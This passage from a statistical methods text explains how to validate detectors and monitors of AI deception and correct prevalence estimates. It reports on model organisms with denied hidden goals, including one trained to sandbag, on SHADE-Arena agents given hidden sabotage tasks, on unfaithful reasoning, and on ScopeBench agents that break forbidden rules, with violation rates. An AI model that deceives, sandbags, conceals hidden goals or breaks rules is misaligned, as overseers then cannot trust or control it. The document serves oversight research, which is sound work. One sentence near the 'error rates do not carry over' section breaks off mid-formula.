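Smith and colleagues' argument is a convincing criticism of anyone who reports a detector's accuracy on strategic deception. It matters less to an audit with a narrower target, such as whether the final message concealed a leaked solution, whatever the model intended. They say that specifying such behaviours would give detectors a useful target. They also think the difficulties can be overcome, partly by testing how a model's behaviour changes with its circumstances. Labels don't have to be certain, because statistical corrections can allow for known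 error rates, but the error rate for labels of intent is unknown.

The workaround that most influenced later research is to ignore intent and label only whether a model states something it believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but the label still depends on what the model believes, and this approach misses models that mislead with true statements.

### Where labels come from

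| Source | How a case gets its label | What can make the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed behaviour | Researchers tell the model to lie or to pursue a hidden task | The model may be playing a part, or may not carry out the instruction |
| Trained-in behaviour | Researchers train the model to have a goal and deny it | The denial may be a reflex, or the model may not believe it has the goal |
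| Elicited beliefs | Researchers ask a question without pressure, then again with it | The pressure may change the belief, and answers also vary by chance |
| Human reading | People apply written rules to a transcript | Readers overlook things and cannot see what the model believed |

Of these sources, only human reading can label the ordinary transcripts an audit is about. The others create new cases, which is useful when the behaviour is rare, but those cases may not resemble real ones. They also need checking. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether trained-in beliefs carry over to situations outside the training data, and found further evidence that model organisms may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about.

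### A probe evaluation from 2026

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) targeted known falsehoods in *Telling FIBS*. They count a model as believing a statement if the preceding text clearly establishes it, if the model asserts it once they remove the pressure to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it in training. Their training set of 163,016 transcripts relies on the first criterion, because a reply that contradicts the preceding text is false whichever model wrote it. Most of the transcripts take an existing conversation, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supply a true or false answer.

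They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They used another model, Claude Fable 5, as the reference, so the estimate misses any mistakes that model shares with the original labels. Even a rate this low can matter when the behaviour is rare. Half the replies in the training set are false, but suppose only 1% of an audit's transcripts contain a falsehood and the labels have a 0.74% error rate in both directions. In 1,000 transcripts, about 10 would be correctly labelled positive and about 7 incorrectly. Measured against these labels, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%.

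Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on labels from several sources. For instructed behaviour, they used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for testing sabotage by AI agents. In half the runs, the system prompt also gave the agent a hidden task, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger. After every step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the supplied answers "No" and "Yes". A judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, identified the step where the hidden task began, and that step and all later ones counted as positive.

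The best result was an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. The advantage was larger when the researchers set each tool to flag only 1% of the negative steps. At that cut-off, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, across SHADE-Arena and a second set of tasks. The researchers chose each cut-off using the same steps they tested the tool on, so they set the 1% rate rather than measuring it.

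The system prompt told the agent that it was a penetration tester helping to stress-test safety systems. An agent that believed this may not have intended to deceive anyone, which is the role-play problem again. Its answer "No" is still false, so the label is valid for known falsehoods, though not necessarily for intent to deceive. The agent's activations also reflect the prompt, which the monitors didn't see. But steps before the hidden task began counted as negative, so a probe that detected only the prompt would have raised many false alarms.

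For elicited beliefs, the researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in ten out of ten attempts. They then added a hint towards either that answer or a different one. The supplied claim was that the model would have given the same answer without the hint, which is false if the hint changed the answer. Ten attempts are a fairly good filter for stable beliefs, but a model that chooses its favourite option 90% of the time would still pass about 35% of the time.

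The trained-in cases were eight model organisms, each with a hidden goal that it denied having. The probes' AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% on five, but only 63% on a model trained to underperform in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it, in which case the probe's verdict would be correct despite the label. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

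The improvement in that experiment could mean that the model now believes it has the goal, or that the probe needs evidence in the conversation. The probe was trained on falsehoods that contradict earlier text, and the added example provides earlier text for a falsehood to contradict. Auditors should be wary of relabelling cases because the probe missed them, since each such change removes a miss and can only raise the estimated sensitivity.

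### Labels made by adding a hint

Many studies of written reasoning add a hint to a question and treat a switch to the hinted answer as evidence that the hint influenced the model. These labels are noisy too. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 30% of runs with the hint and 6% of runs without it. Then up to a fifth of the hinted answers (6 of every 30) would have occurred without the hint.

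Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, calculate the share that the hint must have caused as

R = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint.

Here R is (0.30 − 0.06)/0.30, or 0.8. This is a lower bound because a hint can also make a model avoid an answer, for instance if the model suspects a trap. If that happened in all 6 runs that would otherwise have given this answer, the hint would have caused all 30 hinted answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore uses both a lower and an upper bound. Neither bound identifies which individual answers the hint caused. Even an answer the model would have given without the hint may have relied on the hint when the model saw it.

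Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also adjusted their results for switches that would have happened by chance. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use R to adjust the true-positive rate of a monitor that reads the chain of thought:

adjusted true-positive rate = min(1, share of hinted answers flagged / R).

If the monitor flags 18 of the 30 hinted answers, the raw rate is 60% and the adjusted rate is 0.60/0.8, or 75%. The adjustment assumes that all 18 flags fell on the 24 answers that the hint must have caused. If 6 of the flags fell on answers that would have occurred anyway, the monitor caught only 12 of the 24, or 50%. The adjusted rate is therefore an upper limit on sensitivity, and it can reach 100% for a monitor that flags a random 80% of the hinted answers.

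To penalise monitors that flag too much, Lewis-Lim and colleagues multiply the adjusted rate by

√(specificity without the hint × specificity with the hint),

where the second specificity covers only runs that didn't give the hinted answer. With specificities of 95% and 90%, the score in the example is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69. They include only questions on which the hint has a positive effect, and they choose those questions using 60% of the runs and calculate the score on the rest. Otherwise, lucky runs could get a question into the study and then make the hint look more powerful than it is.

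The noise can also differ between models. For one kind of hint in medical questions, training Olmo3-7B to reason more briefly raised the hint's effect from 25 to 39 percentage points. If both versions gave the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint, R would be 71% before training and 80% after. Comparing how often the two versions disclose the hint, without adjusting for R, would mix a difference in disclosure with a difference in label quality.

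### Drawing the validation sample

For behaviour that readers can judge, the best validation sample comes from the audit's own transcripts. The sample should be random, as Dell and Rambachan advise, but the auditor can sample some groups of transcripts at a higher rate, as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The auditor then weights each label by 1 divided by that chance.

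The sample has to include transcripts that the detector didn't flag. Reading only the flagged ones reveals how many flags are false but nothing about what the detector missed. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 1,700 of 10,000 transcripts. The auditor reads 1 in 10 of the flagged transcripts and 1 in 20 of the others:

| | Transcripts | Read | Concealment found | Weight | Estimated total |
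|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,700 | 170 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 8,300 | 415 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

The weighted estimate of sensitivity is 80% (800/1,000), with a 95% interval of about 10 points either side. Without weights, it would be 89% (80/90). More than 90% of the variance in the weighted estimate comes from the unflagged transcripts, where the estimate depends on ten cases.

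The auditor can narrow the interval by reading more of the transcripts that score just below the detector's cut-off. If a tenth of the unflagged transcripts score near the cut-off and contain three-quarters of the misses, reading 215 of those and 200 of the rest would shrink the interval to about 8 points either side for the same amount of reading. The auditor still needs to read some low-scoring transcripts, because the detector may have given the most serious misses very low scores.

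Readers should give their verdicts without seeing the tool's. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested language-model scanners that look for problems such as answers left where an agent can find them. Five people graded the transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a violation) to 3 (a clear violation that affects whether the task passes), and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. But they could see the scanner's output for the 742 test transcripts. A reader who tends to accept that output will make the scanner look more accurate than it is.

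People reading blind would have been very unlikely to find some of the problems that the scanners found. A sensible compromise is to record a reader's blind verdict, show them the tool's output, and then record any change. A second reader should review the disagreements between the first reader and the tool, along with a random sample of the agreements, because reviewing only the disagreements will never correct an error that both share. Hiding which model wrote the transcript is also wise, since Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

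### How many positive cases

Only cases that really contain the behaviour provide information about sensitivity. For an interval of d either side, a simple random sample needs about

1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / d²

positive cases. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of transcripts contain the behaviour.

| True sensitivity | Positives for ±10 points | Positives for ±5 points | Transcripts to read for ±5 points |
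|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 3,850 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 2,460 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 1,390 |

At a prevalence of 1%, the last column would be ten times as large. The formula also fails when the detector catches every positive case. If it catches 20 out of 20, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% on its miss rate.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Ten positives from each of six tasks contain less information than 60 from 60 different tasks. If the detector's successes have a correlation of 0.3 within a task, the 60 positives are equivalent to 60/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 16, independent ones. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, and they warn that their intervals understate the variation between questions.

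Ruling out a high rate of violations takes fewer transcripts than measuring sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 transcripts graded by people, or 120 graded by a scanner, are enough to rule out a violation rate of 5% if none contains a violation. They assume that people catch 80% of violations and scanners catch 50%. The figures match the rule of three adjusted for missed violations, since 3/(0.05 × 0.8) is 75 and 3/(0.05 × 0.5) is 120. If the scanner caught only 20% of violations, the auditor would need 300 transcripts.

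When positives are too rare to collect, the auditor has to create some. Mohl and colleagues found few clear violations in their natural transcripts, so they altered tasks to produce more. They used these artificial cases to develop the scanners but kept them out of the final test. An auditor who has to estimate sensitivity from artificial cases should report that estimate separately from any based on real ones.

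### From test cases to real use

A detector's error rates can change when it is applied to different cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues set cut-offs that flagged 5% of honest transcripts held out from training, then applied them to the test with hints. On the larger models, their most flexible probe flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers, close to the intended rate, and caught 53% to 97% of false ones. On the two smallest models, the same probe and one other flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers. An auditor who assumed the 5% rate still held for those models would badly underestimate the false alarms.

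Test cases are also often easier than real ones. To test probes on political falsehoods by Chinese models, Hollinsworth and colleagues had a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness. They used only answers that scored below 10 or above 90, which excluded 81% to 92% of answers, depending on the model. This makes the labels more reliable, but the measured sensitivity applies only to blatant falsehoods. Suppose a probe catches 95% of blatant cases and 40% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity would be 84% on a test set with four blatant cases for every subtle one, but 51% in real use if the proportions were reversed.

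Sensitivity can also differ sharply between kinds of misalignment. Across the eight model organisms, it ranged from 5% to 94% at cut-offs that flagged at most 2% of honest answers. The average sensitivity over the eight would apply to a new model only if its hidden goal came from a similar mix.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to check in real use than the miss rate. If at most 1% of real transcripts contain the behaviour and a detector flags 3% of all transcripts, its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 0.03/0.99, or about 3%. The auditor can calculate this limit without new labels. The flag rate does not limit the miss rate in the same way, and the auditor can estimate the miss rate only by finding cases that the detector missed.

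## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs from an imperfect detector

Suppose a detector flags 6% of 10,000 reasoning traces for concealment, and a validation sample puts its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 96%. The flags include real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

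Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.02/0.76, or 2.6%, so about 263 of the 10,000 traces contain concealment. The detector flags 211 of them, along with 389 of the 9,737 clean traces, so only about 35% of its 600 flags are correct.

The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 1.3% if the specificity were 95%. At 94%, false alarms alone would account for every flag, so the corrected prevalence would be zero.

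The raw flagged share overstates rare behaviours and understates common ones. Misses and false alarms balance at a prevalence of

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)].

For this detector the balance point is 0.04/0.24, or 17%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise the same criticism. That judge's balance point is 20%, so the correction changed the rate by less than one percentage point for pairs of AI reviewers, whose raw rate was about 20%. The change was larger for pairs that included a human, whose raw rates were 5% to 8%.

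### Precision depends on prevalence

The 35% is the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision changes with the prevalence even if the detector stays the same:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / flagged share.

| Prevalence | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.0% | 95% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 69% |
| 2.6% | 6.0% | 35% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 2% |

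If a developer tests this detector on a set in which half the traces contain concealment, its precision will be 95%. An auditor who assumed the same precision for the 600 flags would report about 570 real cases instead of 211.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this mistake on financial data, where official calendars show when announcements took place. Their detector treated sudden price moves in US stock-index futures as signs of an economic announcement. They ran it on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, on the first Friday of each month (when jobs figures usually appear) and on the range of business days when inflation figures might appear. Announcements took place on 100%, 82% and 10.5% of these dates, respectively, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%. Averaging the precision on the Federal Reserve and jobs dates would have predicted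 95.5% for the inflation dates, more than five times the true figure.

The precision formula predicted 17.7%, very close to the observed value, but Huang and colleagues had entered the sensitivity measured on the inflation dates themselves. Their counts imply a sensitivity of about 66% on those dates and 90% on the Federal Reserve dates, so the sensitivity didn't carry over unchanged either.

### An interval that includes the detector's uncertainty

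A confidence interval for the prevalence has to allow for chance in the validation sample as well as in the audited traces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the approximate variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the flagged share of n traces, θ is the prevalence, Se is the sensitivity measured on m₁ traces with the behaviour, and Sp is the specificity measured on m₀ clean traces.

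Suppose the auditor measured the specificity on 500 clean traces and the sensitivity on 100 traces with concealment. Uncertainty about the specificity alone gives a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. The corresponding margins are 0.6 points for the flagged share and 0.3 for the sensitivity. Because variances add, the combined margin is √(2.2² + 0.6² + 0.3²), or 2.3 points, and the interval runs from 0.3% to 4.9%.

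An auditor who ignored the detector's errors would report 6% with an interval from 5.5% to 6.5%, which is far from the corrected estimate. Running the detector on more traces would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from the specificity estimate. To reduce the specificity's share of the margin to 0.5 points, the auditor would need about 9,700 clean traces with trusted labels, nearly as many traces as the audit contains.

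For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one success and one failure to each validation count, and about two of each to the flags. The adjusted interval here runs from 0.04% to 4.8%. In their simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the adjusted 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every prevalence. The interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true value, except at a few prevalences.

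### Dividing the labelling budget

A one-point error in the specificity changes the estimate by (1 − θ)/(Se + Sp − 1), or 1.3 points. A one-point error in the sensitivity changes it by θ/(Se + Sp − 1), or 0.03 points. Most of the labels should therefore go to clean traces. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

The auditor doesn't know the error rates in advance, so they first estimate both from a pilot of, say, ten traces of each kind, and then apply the rule to the whole budget. In the example, the ratio is 7, so a budget of 600 labels would cover 525 clean traces and 75 with concealment.

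This rule assumes a detector accurate enough for the flagged share to be close to the prevalence. Here it is more than twice the prevalence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a ratio without that shortcut:

m₀/m₁ = (1 − θ)√[Sp(1 − Sp)] / (θ√[Se(1 − Se)]).

The ratio of clean traces to traces with concealment comes to about 18, or 569 to 31. The two rules differ little in practice, giving margins of 2.3 and 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for an equal split.

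Finding the right traces is a bigger problem, because nobody knows which kind a trace is before reading it. At a prevalence of 2.6%, an auditor would have to read about 1,200 random traces to find 31 with concealment, and Choi and colleagues leave this screening work out of their comparison. A simple random sample of 600 traces, with about 584 clean ones and 16 with concealment, would also give a margin of 2.2 points. When a behaviour is rare, random sampling already puts nearly all the labels on clean traces, where they are needed for the correction.

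### Prediction-powered inference

The auditor can also correct the estimate without calculating a sensitivity or specificity. Since a measurement is the true value plus an error, the average true value is the average measurement minus the average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a general method, known as PPI:

estimate = average output on all n traces − average of (output − trusted label) on the m validation traces.

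The 95% interval extends

1.96 × √[Var(output)/n + Var(output − label)/m]

either side. This holds for large samples whatever pattern the tool's errors follow, provided that the validation traces are a random sample from the same population and that nobody used their labels to train the tool.

Suppose the auditor reads 600 further traces, drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000:

| | Concealment present | Concealment absent |
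|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 558 |

The detector flags 39 of the 600 traces (6.5%), but only 15 of the 600 contain concealment (2.5%), so it overstates the rate by 4.0 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 6.0% gives a PPI estimate of 2.0%.

Simply counting the labels would have given 2.5%. PPI lowers this by 0.5 points because the sample happens to have a flagged share 0.5 points higher than the full audit. That is too large an adjustment, because it treats every surplus flag as a surplus case when only 12 of the 39 flags are correct. The tuned version in *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ:

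estimate = prevalence in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all traces − flagged share of the sample).

With λ at 0 the method ignores the detector and uses the labels alone, and with λ at 1 it is plain PPI. For a yes-or-no detector, the best value according to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, is

λ = n/(n + m) × (share of flagged traces with the behaviour − share of unflagged traces with it).

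In the sample, 30.8% of flagged traces and 0.5% of unflagged ones contain concealment, so λ is 0.94 × (0.308 − 0.005), or 0.29. The tuned estimate is 2.5% − 0.29 × 0.5%, or about 2.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1.8% with the error rates from this sample, because the estimated specificity is 95.4% rather than 96%.

PPI also works for scores, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, whereas the Rogan–Gladen method needs categories. Lee and colleagues extend the Rogan–Gladen method to more than two categories, but a judge with seven labels then requires a seven-by-seven table of error rates, and enough trusted cases in every category to estimate those rates.

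### Which method to use

The methods need different inputs and differ in precision. This table gives each method's approximate 95% margin of error for the example with 600 trusted labels, calculated with large-sample formulas.

| Method | Margin | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.2 points | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation sample and the audit |
| Plain PPI | ±1.7 points | The validation sample is random |
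| Counting the labels alone | ±1.3 points | The validation sample is random |
| Tuned PPI | ±1.1 points | The validation sample is random |

Ignoring the detector would be better than using plain PPI or Rogan–Gladen here. Plain PPI has to estimate the detector's average error, and the errors vary more (variance 0.043) than the behaviour itself (0.026). Tuned PPI gives a modest gain over ignoring the detector. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about R², the squared correlation between the detector's output and the truth. R² is 0.26 for this detector, so tuned PPI saves about a quarter of the labels.

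Chen and colleagues prove that, for large random samples, tuned PPI is more precise than plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, unless the detector is perfect. Tuned PPI is also as precise as any standard method can be using only yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned PPI intervals.

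They also tested the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as a judge and human choices for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless. But applying the standard formula to the 41 to 49 human choices alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these judges don't seem to have added anything.

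Choi and colleagues found that few judges make the Rogan–Gladen correction worthwhile. They had eight models grade one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and graded model, and compared how many labels the correction and direct counting need. The correction needed fewer labels for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 graded about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the correction still needed four times as many labels as direct counting. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be almost as accurate.

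Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to beat direct counting, and this condition is harder to meet for rare behaviours. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a prevalence of 50% and about 97.6% at a prevalence of 2.6%.

The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the validation sample can have a different prevalence from the audit, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose half the traces in the validation set contain concealment and the detector flags 42% of the set, an average error of −8 points. PPI would add 8 points to the 6% flagged in the audit and estimate a prevalence of 14%. Counting the validation labels would give 50%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 2.6%. It is therefore the natural choice when the auditor had to create or search for the positive cases.

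An auditor who can choose which traces to read does even better by reading a larger share of the flagged ones and weighting the labels, as when estimating sensitivity. With 174 random flagged traces and 426 random unflagged ones, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the 426 would probably include only two or three missed cases, too few for the usual formula to be reliable.

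### When the error rates do not carry over

Judges often do worse on some kinds of trace than on others. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded whether web agents had succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third.

If the error rates differ between the validation sample and the audit, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is off by

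A detector's sensitivity (Se) is the share of cases with the behaviour that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of cases without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. The standard estimate of how often the behaviour occurs is (observed flag rate + assumed Sp − 1) / (assumed Se + assumed Sp − 1). If the behaviour's true rate is θ, the bias in this estimate is [θ × (true Se − assumed Se) + (1 − θ) × (assumed Sp − true Sp)] / (assumed Se + assumed Sp − 1).

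Suppose the auditor measured the 96% specificity on short traces, but the specificity on the audit's longer traces is 94%. If the true prevalence is 2.6%, the estimate would be too high by 0.974 × 0.02/0.76, or 2.6 percentage points, making it twice the true value. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, and labelling more short traces wouldn't change that. The same problem can occur if an auditor applies error rates measured on one model to another.

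One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of trace, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose runs fell into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. Correcting each group separately gave an average error of 18.8 points with 600 labels, and still 7.7 points with 4,800.

A random audit kept the average error at about 2 points. For this they used a more general form of PPI, augmented inverse-probability weighting. It starts with a prediction for every run, based on the judge's verdict and the features of the run. For each run that a person has read, it then adds

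(trusted label − prediction) / chance of being selected for reading.

The average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the auditor controls each run's chance of being selected. In a test with four simulated agents, estimates that used a single sensitivity and specificity were off by up to 24.5 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. The random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. Ameur and colleagues recommend such audits as the default when people can read some of the runs.

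### How the corrections break down

A judge's false-positive and false-negative rates can each look tolerable even when their sum is too close to 1 to give a reliable estimate. A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 40% flags 60% of all traces at any prevalence, so its flags contain no information about prevalence, and the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero. When the denominator is just above zero, small errors in the numerator cause large errors in the estimate.

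In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found real judges in this range. Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.25) when it graded the biology answers of the model Gemma 3 12B. The interval includes 1, so the judge may have been no better than chance. At a sum of 1.09, a one-point error in the specificity could change the corrected estimate by up to 11 points. Fiedler recommends checking the sum and its interval before trusting any correction. Tuned PPI is less vulnerable because λ shrinks towards zero for a useless judge, but it then relies almost entirely on the human labels.

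Correction can also make an estimate less accurate if the validation sample is too small. In the example, the raw flagged share is 3.4 points too high. If the auditor had measured the specificity on only 50 clean traces, the standard error of the corrected estimate would have been about 3.6 points, at least as large as the bias the correction was meant to remove.

With so few labels, corrected estimates can fall below zero. If the specificity in the example were 93%, the formula would give −1.4%, because the auditor would expect more false alarms than there are flags. Negative estimates occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to detect recommendations of items missing from a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The researchers kept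 the raw rates as their main result.

Auditors usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but a zero estimate does not show that the behaviour never occurs. The replacement also biases averages over several groups upward. If the behaviour is absent everywhere, half the estimates might be +1% and half −1%. Their average is correctly zero, but it becomes 0.5% if the negative estimates are set to zero. Auditors should therefore average the original values and report the interval.

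The sensitivity also has to refer to the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, measured its judge's sensitivity by type of failure, but its flag rate was a share of conversational turns. It therefore presents its corrected rates only as a rough illustration. A detector might also flag 80% of the transcripts that contain concealment but only 30% of the individual steps where it occurs. Using the 80% to correct a share of steps would underestimate the prevalence. If the detector flags nothing, no correction of the flagged share can recover the prevalence.

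Rare behaviours are hard to estimate with any method. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 98% of the example detector's flags would be false, and an error of 0.1 points in the specificity would more than double the Rogan–Gladen estimate or make it negative. PPI does not use the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it still needs positive cases. A random sample of 600 traces would have a 55% chance of containing none, and the usual interval from the labels alone would then have zero width. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model's predictions to choose what to label, reports that its intervals for a dataset of rare events contained the true value far less often than they should have.

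Small samples also weaken the *PPI++* guarantee that tuning is never worse than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the method must estimate the tuning parameter λ from the same few labels, even if the tool has judged an unlimited number of cases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that results departed noticeably from its formulas with fewer than 20 labels.

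### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analysis rules out negative estimates from the start. Before seeing the data, the auditor chooses a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity is. The analysis then gives more weight to combinations of values that fit the data well. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) develops a similar approach for PPI.

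The choice of prior matters most when the validation sample is small. In the example, the specificity was measured on 500 clean traces and the sensitivity was fixed at 80%. A flat prior then gives an average prevalence of 2.5%, while a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has an average of 1%, gives 1.4%. If the auditor had measured the specificity on 5,000 clean traces, the Beta(1, 99) prior would give about 2.4%.

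Priors can also have unintended effects. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, investigated a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in which 77 of 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne tested positive. The test had given 3 false positives among 800 samples from before the pandemic. When the statisticians added donor characteristics such as postcode and age to the model, the estimated prevalence kept falling.

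The priors favoured a higher prevalence but lowered the estimate, because of a feedback between parts of the model. The prior for each characteristic was weak, but together the priors implied that a prevalence near the middle of the range was more likely than one near zero. This conflicted with the data, which showed very few positive tests. A lower estimate of the specificity partly resolved the conflict, but it also meant that more of the positive tests were treated as false alarms, which lowered the estimated prevalence.

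In simulations, the effect weakened as the sample used to measure specificity grew. An auditor who adjusts for features such as trace length or topic could have the same problem. Kuh and colleagues advise building such models one layer at a time. It also helps to check what overall prevalence the priors imply, and whether the estimated specificity changes while the validation data stay the same.

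### An agent evaluation that applies the correction

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often AI agents break the rules of a security test. Each of its 30 tasks asks the agent to recover a secret code that it can reach only by doing something the instructions forbid, such as reassigning a helpdesk ticket to itself, so an agent that submits the code must have broken the rules. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the other runs, because those agents may have broken the rules too.

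Eight models completed 1,440 runs under these rules. The submitted codes proved 227 violations, and the judge flagged 331 of the other 1,213 runs, or 27.3%. An expert then reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. Flagged runs made up half of this sample but only 27.3% of the runs it represents, so Caldwell and colleagues reweighted the results. The specificity is

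0.727 / (0.727 + 0.273 × 14/50), or 90.5%,

and the sensitivity is 100%. They applied the correction only to the runs without a submitted code:

violation rate = proven share + (1 − proven share) × (judge's flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For Claude Opus 4.8, the estimate is 0.094 + 0.906 × (0.227 − 0.095)/0.905, or 22.6%. For five of the models, the table converts rates of following the rules into violation rates.

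| Model | Proven violations | Flagged among the rest | Uncorrected rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 49.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% (47.0–76.0) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.0% | 24.3% | 39.4% | 33.1% (20.4–46.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 22.6% (9.2–36.8) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.4% | 20.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% (4.4–30.2) |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.4% (0.6–13.3) |

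Trinity's corrected rate is the same as its proven rate. The judge flagged 9.3% of its remaining runs, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone, so the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers set to zero. The correction therefore treats all 16 of Trinity's flagged runs as false alarms. That may be wrong, because the specificity is an average over eight models and Trinity's own could be higher.

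The correction also depends heavily on where the specificity estimate comes from. Caldwell and colleagues had first tested the judge on 100 other runs labelled by five people. Its specificity there was only 65.4%, based on 26 clean runs, and the labellers had disagreed about many of those. With that figure, the correction for runs without a submitted code would have given a negative rate for six of the eight models. The blinded review is a better source because its cases come from the runs that needed correcting.

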